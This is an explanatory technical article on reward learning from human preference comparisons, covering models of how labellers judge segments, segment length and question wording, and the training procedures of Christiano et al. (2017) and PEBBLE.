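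After fitting the scale of the rewards, the researchers calculated each model's average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers from the full dataset. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of 54% under partial return and 56% under regret, so regret's advantage is real but small. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts.

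A more direct test compares pairs with the same difference in partial return. When the first segment's partial return was lower by exactly 1, subjects were more likely to choose that segment the more its state values had improved relative to those of the second. The same was true when its partial return was lower by exactly 2. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, so subjects were using something besides the rewards inside the segment.

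The researchers also fitted a model in which each part of deterministic regret had its own weight. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. These two weights would be 0 and 0 under partial return, 1 and 0 under bootstrapped return with correct expectations, and 1 and −1 under regret. The subjects gave the final state's value almost full weight but allowed for an easy or difficult start only about half as much as regret implies, which puts them roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return. This mixed model had a loss of 0.55, the lowest of all.

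Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. The delivery study instead estimated the share from its data, and including random answers did not improve the fit of any model.

To test whether a better fit leads to better behaviour, the researchers divided the preferences into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy with the true rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, the regret and partial return models both always produced near-optimal policies, and regret usually scored slightly higher. With sets of 18 to 90 preferences, regret produced near-optimal policies more often, although its lead in average score was not statistically significant for the smallest sets. Regret also matched or beat bootstrapped return with optimal state values, which the researchers called "expected return", at every set size.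 On 100 other maps with the same rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between regret and partial return.

Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values depend on the reward function, which keeps changing during the fit, so an exact calculation would have to solve the task again after every adjustment. The researchers avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording how much of each kind of reward each policy would collect on average from each state. For any new set of rewards, they could then use the value of the best of the 70 as an estimate of the optimal value. Fitting was still slower than with partial return, and the loss rose and fell in cycles. The reward function had six features, far fewer than the thousands of weights in Christiano's reward networks.

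### Labellers who don't know the best policy

The regret model relies on the assumption that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. The delivery study partly tested this assumption by using a map on which bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. Regret still fitted better than partial return, although the subjects had learned the rules, practised on the map and could see all of it.

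Marklund and Van Roy object that people often want an AI system precisely because they can't work out the best decisions themselves. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make a similar point in *SP3O*. In their model, a person adds up the rewards in the segment and then estimates, with bounded error, how the policy shown in it would continue. The person needs some idea of how the current agent behaves but doesn't have to know what an ideal agent would do.

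What labellers expect of the agent can also change which answer is best. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A labeller who scores by regret will prefer it, and if the trained car then drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal advantage in the regret formula with the advantage under whatever policy the labeller imagines the agent will follow:

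$$-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

One human study found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. In separate experiments with simulated labellers, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies than holding a more realistic belief. This suggests that labellers should judge with the agent's likely final ability in mind, though they are not in a good position to know it. If comparisons are unlimited and error-free, and the agent is capable of any policy, labellers should instead assume optimal behaviour.

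### Separating the goal from the expectations

Labellers can also be wrong about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy use the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the robot starts in square 2 of a seven-square corridor and the treasure is in square 7. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives −1. In segment A the robot moves left once, to square 1, which is a dead end. In segment B it moves right twice, to square 4.

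One labeller knows the corridor's layout and values square 1 at 5 and square 4 at 8. The bootstrapped returns are −1 + 5 = 4 for A and −2 + 8 = 6 for B, so this labeller chooses B with a probability of 88%. A second labeller wants the treasure just as much but wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving square 1 on the left reappears in square 7. This labeller values square 1 at 10. The bootstrapped returns are then 9 for A and 6 for B, and the labeller chooses A with a probability of 95%. Partial return predicts that both labellers choose A with a probability of 73%, because A is one move shorter.

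Now suppose that the fit assumes that labellers judge by regret, and that the agent's model of the corridor includes the walls. The second labeller thinks moving left from square 1 is an excellent decision. In the agent's model this move only bumps into the wall, so the fit can make it optimal only by attaching a large reward to it, and the learned reward then describes a goal that the labeller never had.

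Fitting bootstrapped return avoids this by estimating two functions from the same comparisons, the reward $r$ and the labeller's expectations $V$. The fit can separate them because $V$ affects a segment's score only through its last state, while $r$ counts at every step. If two segments end in the same square, $V$ cancels and the labeller's choice depends only on the rewards. Pairs that end in different squares then show what the labeller expects from each square. The second labeller's mistake appears in $V$ as a high value for square 1. After the fit, the agent discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and its own knowledge of the corridor.

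Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones, so the person prefers the future with the higher expected total reward over the long run. The second is that the person imagines how things will continue after each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future that starts with that clip. The imagined continuation can be wrong about both the agent and the environment.

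According to the Alignment Theorem, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all of the person's preferences between segments, and in every such pair, $r$ also ranks whole futures as the person would. False expectations don't affect this ranking. They change $V$, but otherwise they only change the reward of every step by the same constant, which is the average reward per step in the future the person imagines. Adding a constant to every step of an endless future doesn't change which of two futures is better.

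The constant is the same everywhere only if the imagined future does not depend on the clip in the long run. The second axiom therefore requires that the share of time spent in each state eventually settles to the same values wherever the agent starts. This rules out a labeller who believes that a robot that falls over will never get up, while one that keeps its balance will walk forever. The theorem also covers only endless trajectories. In a task that the agent can end early, like the delivery task, adding a constant to the reward for every move can change the best policy.

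Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated labellers on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The goal for both was that the robot reach the top right corner and stay there. One labeller's model of the grid had the walls in the right places, and the other's had the grid wrapping around, so it placed a high value on all the corners. The labellers compared random three-step segments and answered according to bootstrapped return, with the usual logistic noise. To make the problem harder, the researchers left out pairs that ended in the same square. The fit recovered the same reward function from both labellers, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

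### Which model suits which labeller

A researcher usually doesn't know how labellers judge segments, so it matters how well each model works when its assumptions about them are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy worked this out for unlimited comparisons. For labellers who judge by regret, they also assumed that the agent knows the environment. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward ranks the agent's possible futures as the labeller would, and "no" means it may not.

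| How the labeller judges | Fit assumes partial return | Fit assumes regret | Fit assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return works for labellers who judge by partial return because it includes partial return as a special case, with $V$ equal to 0 in every state. Regret doesn't include it, and Marklund and Van Roy give a simple example where assuming regret goes wrong. An agent in a good state can stay there for a reward slightly below 0, or leave for a reward of 0 and enter a bad state where every action has a reward of −1. Someone who compares single steps by partial return will tend to prefer leaving, because its immediate reward is slightly higher. If we fit a reward function assuming regret,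 this preference counts as evidence that leaving is the better decision, so the agent leaves.

No model works for a labeller who judges by regret and has false beliefs about the environment. Such a labeller scores every step according to those beliefs, so the error affects the whole segment and a value for the last state can't account for it. When labellers judge by bootstrapped return, fitting a model that assumes partial return can also produce a reward that reflects what they expect rather than what they want.

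### The price of a second function

The table assumes unlimited comparisons, and the simulations show how many more can be needed to fit the extra function $V$. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's contractors needed, 15,000 comparisons would take 13 to 21 hours, to learn the rewards of 25 squares. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for a robot task, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the simulation learned each square separately, without a neural network. Still, the labeller would have to answer extra comparisons to fit $V$, which the agent wouldn't use afterwards.

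Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the labeller's expectations by 2, 4 or 8 and left the rewards unchanged. The larger the expectations, the more they determine each answer, and the less we can learn from it about the rewards. Expectations are naturally large in many tasks. On the delivery map, one move can make the difference between the usual loss of 1 and a loss of 50, so the value of the last square often matters far more than anything the van collected on the way.

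Choosing pairs that end in the same state sped learning up again, most of all when expectations were large. Using only such pairs would also make the new model unnecessary, because $V$ cancels and bootstrapped return and partial return then give the same predictions. Such pairs are easy to find on a grid of 25 squares, but two random segments from a simulated robot with dozens of joints will almost never end in the same position.

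Assmus and colleagues assume that labellers' expectations follow the agent's current ability. If so, those expectations may change during labelling, because Christiano's agent improves while people are still comparing clips. In the first hour a labeller may expect a leaning robot to fall, and in the fifth hour expect it to recover, but a single function $V$ cannot represent both expectations.

Researchers can assume a particular $V$ instead of learning it freely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return with the optimal value function, which again assumes that labellers know the best policy. Assmus and colleagues use the value of the current policy plus a limited error, and train the agent from the comparisons without learning a reward function.

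Marklund and Van Roy's labellers were all simulated and answered exactly as the model assumes. The people in the delivery study also made some allowance for where a segment started, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would let their model cover labellers who judge by deterministic regret. The added term should let it cover these people too, but it would be a third function to estimate from the same answers.

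## Choosing segment length and wording the question

Researchers can change what people judge instead of looking for a formula that fits their judgements. A longer segment leaves less of the future to guess at, but it takes more time to judge and gives less information about which step mattered. The wording of the question can also lead labellers to count only what happens in the segment, or to include what they expect to happen next.

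### How long a segment should be

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second segments for the robot tasks, which came to between 15 and 60 steps because the length of a step varies by task. For the Atari games they used 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. They found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame, so doubling the length of a clip adds information to each answer but less than doubles it. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look alike and one label covers more steps.

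The best clip length depends on how long people take to answer. Labellers spent a while working out what they were looking at in very short clips, while for longer clips their response time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held.

For example, suppose an answer takes 3 seconds for any clip of up to 1 second, 6 seconds for a 2-second clip and 9 seconds for a 3-second clip. The best length is then 1 second. Cutting the clip to half a second saves no time and loses information. Lengthening it to 2 seconds doubles the answer time but less than doubles the information, so the labeller would do better to judge two pairs of 1-second clips.

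The rule makes good use of the labeller's time, but it doesn't guarantee that the clip shows enough to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. An agent trained on simulated answers about clips of the same length eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and hard to evaluate, which would explain why only the agent trained on human answers failed. However, they did just one run with human labels, and they also mention inconsistent contractors as a possible problem across the Atari games.

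"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested single frames on the robot tasks, using 700 answers per run from a program instead of a person. The results were much worse than with clips, and human confusion can't explain the gap because no humans gave answers. People would probably have done even worse, because most of the robots are supposed to move to the right, and a person can't see speed in a still picture, while a program can read it from the simulator.

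Longer clips also reduce the number of ties in games where points are rare. Suppose the agent scores on one step in a hundred, at random. Two single frames would both show no points 98% of the time, compared with about 60% for two 25-step clips.

Kharyal and colleagues asked people to rate clips one at a time. For the Hopper robot, they considered 50 steps too short to assess the behaviour and set a maximum of 200 because much longer clips tend to be harder for reward-learning methods. They report no experiment that compared lengths. The number of steps also doesn't determine how long a person watched. At the step lengths in Christiano's robot tasks, 50 steps could last anywhere from 1.25 to 5 seconds. Hopper clips that ended in a fall were shorter, so a clip's length gave raters a clue to its quality.

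Simulated labellers make it easier to vary segment length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tried seven lengths from 1 to 20 steps on simulated answers. Longer segments led to much better policies in one of four tests, slightly better policies in two and no improvement in the other. These labellers never lost track of a long segment, so the tests only measure how much information an answer contains. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) mathematically studies a related trade-off for people who score each segment of a run, such as by giving a thumbs up or down to each part of a car journey. Cutting the run into more segments yields more observations but requires more questions.

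### The answers a labeller can give

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to answer "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For the Atari games, they asked contractors to use "can't tell" only if truly confused.

Other researchers discourage ties. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared robot segments and were asked to avoid the "equal" button. To help with close calls, the interface displayed each segment's true return above the animation. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. If volunteers used the displayed return to break a tie, their answer relied on the true reward, which nobody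 would have in a real application.

A labeller could also say how strongly they prefer a segment, but Cao and colleagues tested this only with simulated grades.

Another option is to rank several segments at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best segment, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\sigma^{(1)}$ is the segment ranked first out of $K$, the probability of the whole ranking is

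$$\hat P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat R(\sigma^{(j)})}}$$

For three segments with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the labeller picks the best one first with probability 67%, then the better of the other two with probability 73%. The chance of ranking all three correctly is therefore 49%. With two segments, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

A ranking of five segments implies ten pairwise comparisons, but people may struggle to rank several segments that differ only slightly. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can produce a ranking in a single call and doesn't get tired.

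### Vision-language models as labellers

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether rankings from such a model train better robots than pairwise choices. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. After each run, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna four questions. In some versions of the experiment, the model chose between two still images from the robot's past behaviour, and in others it ranked three, four or five images by progress on the task. The researchers repeated each version five times.

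| Task | Success with pairs | Success with rankings of 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 89% | 74%, 86%, 81% |
| Door | 39% | 40%, 48%, 54% |
| Button | 38% | 22%, 41%, 26% |

Rankings had no consistent advantage over pairs, even though four rankings of five images imply 40 pairwise comparisons and four pairs give only four. Standard errors reached 20 percentage points, so five repetitions could easily have missed a real difference. Breaking each ranking into pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model worked about as well as fitting the whole ranking. One of the nine comparisons between these two methods looked significant, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

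Katkuri and colleagues' oracle baseline, which didn't depend on the vision-language model, reached 100% on the door and 88% on the button, so the format of the answers was not the main obstacle on those tasks. The models they tried were sensitive to the camera view and had trouble with grasping. They chose tasks whose completion is visible in a picture, and made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, no policy succeeded even at a simple reaching task. Like Christiano's single frames, still images can't show whether anything is moving.

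Much simpler programs can supply some of the answers. Cao and colleagues fitted a regression model to the first answers and used it to predict the later ones. On most of their robot tasks, predicting 30% of 1,400 answers lowered the agent's reward little or not at all. When half the answers were predicted, the agents did only about as well as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The original answers were simulated here too.

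### What the 2017 labellers were told

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and to consider only events they saw. For the Atari games they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent with more lives or on a more advanced level deserved no extra credit.

These instructions push labellers towards partial return. Labellers who consider only what is in the clip leave out the value of the last state, which both regret and bootstrapped return include. If they also ignore how the agent got there, they give no credit for a good starting position. A good start would raise the bootstrapped return, because an agent that begins the clip with extra lives usually still has them at the end. For the Hopper, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. A labeller who followed this strictly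 would prefer a robot that dives forward and is about to hit the ground to one that hops steadily but more slowly.

People didn't always judge this way. In the driving game Enduro, contractors were supposed to reward passing other cars, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score, so in this case it helped that contractors looked beyond completed events. They also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling, which would have given them some idea of what usually happens next.

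Other instructions covered cases where contractors might disagree. If the agent was already dead when an Atari clip began, contractors were to treat the clip as average play. If the clip might contain even one frame of the agent dying, they were to treat it as definitely bad. A clip that begins after the agent's death therefore ranks above a clip that shows the death and below a clip of good play.

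Some instructions to contractors covered how to weigh good and bad moments within a clip. For the Reacher, a robot arm that has to keep its tip close to a target, staying at an intermediate distance was better than being near for a while and far for a while. Suppose the tip is at distances of 0 and then 2 in one clip, and stays at 1 for both steps in another. If the reward is minus the distance, both clips total −2. To give the second clip a higher total, the learned reward has to fall more steeply at larger distances. With minus the squared distance, the totals are −4 and −2. The rule for judging clips therefore becomes part of the agent's goal, which rewards steadiness as well as closeness.

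Telling contractors what to prioritise can be useful. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, they were told to put standing upright first. The agent trained on their answers did significantly better than agents trained on simulated answers, apparently because this priority guided learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

Researchers who use a model as the labeller face similar choices when writing the prompt. In *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026), a model called Jev compares two robot clips that begin with the same image and judges which shows more visible progress on the task. The prompt includes warnings against guessing at hidden grasps or forces and against favouring a clip for its sharpness or position on the screen. Jev can also answer that there is insufficient evidence to compare them. As in 2017, the labeller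 should rely on what it can see. But judging progress also involves considering what may happen next, since a hand moving closer to a drawer is progress only because the drawer may open later. If the reward came only when the drawer opened, two clips that ended before then would both have a partial return of 0. The researchers use another model, Qwen, for evaluation, so Jev doesn't assess the results of its own feedback.

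### Steering people towards a preference model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can get people to answer as a chosen preference model predicts, without changing what those people want. They reused the delivery task from the study of partial return and regret, and again taught subjects the rewards. They tried showing subjects a segment's score, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question.

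For each method, they measured whether people's answers came closer to the target model. They also fitted a reward function under that model and checked how often it produced a near-optimal policy, defined as one scoring above 0.9, where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. The two measures didn't always agree. In the table, an answer matches the target if the person chose the segment that the model scores higher.

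| Intervention | Target model | Subjects (intervention / control) | Matching answers (control → intervention) | Near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | more often |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | more often |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | less often |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | more often |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | more often |
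| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | more often |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | more often |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | more often |
| New question, random transitions | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% → 69% | more often |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% → 61% | mixed |

In the first experiment, the interface displayed each segment's partial return as a "score", or its regret as an "opportunity cost". Subjects weren't told to use the number, but in both groups their answers shifted strongly towards the preference model based on it. About a quarter of the answers still disagreed with that model. This method can't be used in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal.

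The second experiment taught people to calculate the score themselves. Subjects judged six practice pairs without guidance, six after an explanation of the rule and six after a warning about how not to judge, with feedback on the last two sets. They then compared 50 pairs from the delivery map. Training made people more certain. The control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for the group trained in regret and 3 for the group trained in partial return.

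The groups were also asked different questions. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while subjects trained in partial return were asked which path had the highest score so far, so we can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question. Both segments in each pair also started in the same state. In that case, regret and bootstrapped return with correct expectations give identical predictions, so training in "regret" was equally training in bootstrapped return.

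Training people in partial return brought their answers closer to that model but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the segment pairs. Most segments were the same length, so the comparisons gave little information about the constant in the reward, the same problem as in the earlier delivery study. They added 50 simulated comparisons in which one segment reached the destination early and the other didn't end. Fitting partial return then produced near-optimal policies more often, including from the untrained group's answers.

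People also agreed less with the partial-return rule than with the regret-based rule, rating them 4.2 and 6.3 respectively on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

In the third experiment, subjects learned a rule on the delivery task and then applied it to a new task with a spaceship, different rewards and a different map. Training in partial return affected their answers on the new task, but training in regret did not. The researchers think that calculating regret and then learning a second task tired people out. Subjects trained in regret did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group and felt less able to calculate the score, but they agreed more with the rule they had learned.

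The researchers also argue that regret had less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed it more closely than trained people followed partial return. But regret matched 73% of the untrained group's answers, while partial return matched 86% of the trained group's. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards on the new task, which is odd because the answers were no closer to the regret model. The researchers compared the learning curves by eye, so this improvement may be chance.

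Changing only the question is the easiest method. To encourage people to judge by partial return, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They chose these by voting among themselves on a shortlist, and didn't report piloting the alternatives. The first question shifted answers towards partial return by a modest but statistically significant amount, while the second had no significant effect. The learned rewards improved in both cases. With either question, people still tended to prefer segments that improved the van's position, so asking about immediate outcomes didn't stop them from considering the future.

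The last experiment used a map with random tunnels, where regret and the change in expected return differ. The question targeting the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this nor the decision-making question moved answers significantly towards its target, but the "start with" question moved them significantly towards regret. It also led to better learned rewards, while the decision-making question helped only with larger datasets.

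All the experiments after the first had only 9 or 10 people per group, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 subjects from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the task. The training experiment's exclusions were uneven, with only 1 of 11 people removed from the regret group but 9 of 19 from each of the other two, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. All the subjects knew the rewards in dollars, and the experiments don't show whether training would work for a task like judging backflips, where people have no such numbers to add up.

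### Setting up the questions

Choosing the length requires a pilot with real labellers and the final interface. *FARPLS* (2024), a study of a labelling system that displays extra information about robot trajectories, found that the extra information made labelling significantly slower overall than with a basic interface, where people took an average of 1,350 seconds for the full set. It also found that the time per pair fell during the session, so labellers should practise first. They can then judge clips of several lengths in random order while the researchers record the time and the number of "can't tell" answers. The shortest length at which time starts to grow steadily is a good starting point. If people often change their answers after seeing what happened next, the clips are too short for them to judge the outcome.

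The wording of the question should match the preference model used to fit the reward. For partial return, there is some evidence for asking about immediate outcomes. For regret, the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" did about as well as the one worded specifically for regret. The instructions also need rules for ties, failures and conflicting priorities. Someone should check whether each rule describes the goal, because rules like the one for the Reacher end up in the learned reward. If the wording changes partway through, the old and new answers may measure different things, so they should not simply be pooled.

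A comprehension test should cover the rules of the task and include at least one pair with an obvious answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, asked whether driving into a roadblock could ever be a good choice (it could), and ended with a pair in which one van hit a sheep. They set the pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores. Setting it in advance would make it harder to choose subjects who give the hoped-for result. Test pairs should also appear among the real questions, because people who answer well in practice may not keep doing so. Among the ten people trained to use the regret rule, practice results didn't predict how well they followed it later, though ten is too few to be sure.

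Researchers can measure agreement by giving some pairs to several labellers and repeating others with left and right swapped. They can estimate the error rate from pairs where the better segment is obvious. If each labeller answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, each gets 5% of the obvious pairs wrong and two labellers agree on about 90% of them. Agreement of 82% would mean that about 20% of answers are random, and the reward function should then be fitted using 20% instead of 10%. Labellers can also agree with each other while all using a different criterion from the one the model assumes. A practice task with known rewards can reveal this if it includes pairs on which partial return and regret favour different segments.

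## Training the agent from the comparisons

The labellers' answers have to reach the agent while it is still learning. Christiano's team ran the agent, the labelling and the reward fitting asynchronously. If the labellers pause, the agent keeps training on the latest version of the learned reward. When new answers arrive, the fitting program updates that reward as the agent learns to maximise it.

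### A reward that changes under the agent

The first comparisons are between clips of the agent acting at random, because it hasn't learned anything yet. Christiano and colleagues collected 175 of the 700 comparisons for the robot tasks this way, and 500 of the 5,500 for the Atari games. They also trained the Atari reward network for 200 epochs before the agent started learning, because an agent that learns from an untrained reward network may pick up a bad policy and never unlearn it.

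After that, labelling slows down. On the robot tasks, the labelling rate after $T$ frames of training was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it halved after 2 million frames and fell to a third after 4 million. The Atari schedule was similar, with 5 million in place of 2 million. The agent needs a good reward from the start, but labels spent early can't cover behaviour it hasn't learned yet. Human contractors followed the schedule only roughly because they worked at uneven rates.

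On the Atari games, the fitting program used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough weight as the total grew. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the first 2,500, including all those from the random policy.

The changing reward also affected the choice of learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods. These use the agent's recent runs to estimate which actions led to more reward than expected, and make those actions more likely. They then discard the runs, so the agent soon stops learning from experience scored under an outdated reward. The team kept the standard settings except for a bonus for acting unpredictably, which they adjusted on the robot tasks. Without enough of this bonus, an agent can settle into one behaviour and never try the behaviour that the next version of the reward favours.

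Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that would have let the agent learn without the labels. The standard robot tasks end a run when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the goal from the ending. They replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about from comparisons, and blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Making all runs equally long also makes the undetermined constant in the reward harmless, because adding it to every step doesn't change which run is best.

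### The Pong agent that never scored

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the failure to a shift in the situations the agent encounters. A random Pong player misses almost every ball, so its clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any scored ones. Comparing these clips can teach the reward network that missing the ball is bad, but provides little evidence about getting the ball past the opponent. The agent then learns to return every ball and spends its time in rallies that the labelled clips rarely showed.

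Suppose the learned reward is −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, including scoring. A game that the agent wins 21–5 totals −5 and an endless rally totals 0, so the agent prefers the rally. The true reward also gives +1 for scoring, so the win would total 16. The learned reward could predict all the early comparisons correctly and still rank these two runs in the wrong order.

Labels collected during training can correct this. Once the agent can keep a rally going, some clips will show it scoring by accident, and a labeller will prefer them to clips where nothing happens. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

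### Choosing which pairs to show

A labeller sees only a tiny share of the possible pairs of segments. To choose which pairs to show, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidates as they needed and had each of the three networks in the ensemble predict which segment the labeller would prefer. The labeller was then shown the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

If the three networks give the first segment a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the comparisons so far haven't settled which segment is better, and an answer will contradict at least one network's prediction. If all three give 50%, the segments may be equally good. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also tested a rule that picks pairs with predictions close to 50%, which would select the second kind of pair as well.

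Some tasks went better when Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead. They call selection by disagreement a crude approximation, but don't explain why it sometimes hurts. One possible reason is that the networks' predictions differ most for strange behaviour, such as a robot tangled up on the floor. Comparisons of such behaviour may improve the reward network without improving a policy that will rarely behave that way. Ideally, the program would choose pairs by how much the answer is likely to improve the agent, but calculating this exactly would require working out how the agent would behave after each possible answer.

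### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. With 700 human labels per task, the agents did nearly as well on most tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained agents on simulated labels. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the Ant task, where human labels worked better because the people giving them were told to prioritize standing upright.

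With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is possible because the learned reward can give the agent credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with simulated labels eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Their Breakout score reached 20, or 50 with enough labels.

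On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They did better than simulated labels on Enduro, because the labellers rewarded progress towards passing a car, and failed most clearly on Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human labels fell short elsewhere because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and labelled at an uneven pace. If a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting, the clips all come from the same stage of the agent's training, and later stages get fewer labels.

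The results with human labels are less certain than the simulated ones because each comes from a single run. The simulated results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. A member of the research team labelled two of the robot tasks, and contractors unfamiliar with the method labelled the other six.

The researchers labelled all the comparisons themselves for three behaviours that had no existing reward function. The Hopper learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

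For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels, or about five hours of work, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. But if the labels had to come from a surgeon at $200 an hour, the same five hours would cost $1,000, and it would be worth spending much more on computing to reduce the number of labels.

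### Reusing old experience

Policy gradient methods work well with a changing reward because they discard experience, but this also makes them slow. Off-policy methods learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy produced. They store each step in a replay buffer, as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and train on it many times. However, the stored rewards become outdated as the learned reward changes. If the reward for a crouch was 0.5 under the first version of the learned reward and is −0.2 under the current one, an agent that trains on the old value will keep learning to crouch.

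In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues kept the stored rewards up to date by recalculating every reward in the buffer each time the reward network changed. This takes some computing but no new experience or labels, since the stored states and actions don't change. The agent can then train on its entire history as though the current reward had applied from the beginning.

They also changed what happens before the first comparison. Instead of showing people random flailing, they first had the agent explore without any labels, for a reward based on how far each state is from similar states in the buffer:

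$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state that the agent has visited. A robot gets more reward for moving into unfamiliar positions than for lying in the same one. By the time a person starts labelling, the clips show varied, coherent movements that are easier to tell apart. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, had dealt with the slow start by adding demonstrations, but Lee and colleagues didn't want to rely on someone who could provide them.

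The PEBBLE paper reports better results than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Later methods often follow PEBBLE in training an off-policy agent on relabelled experience.

### Planning to find out what people want

PEBBLE's agent explores widely before it gets labels, but then mostly tries to maximise the current learned reward. The agent in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps seeking out behaviour that it is uncertain about while labels are still available.

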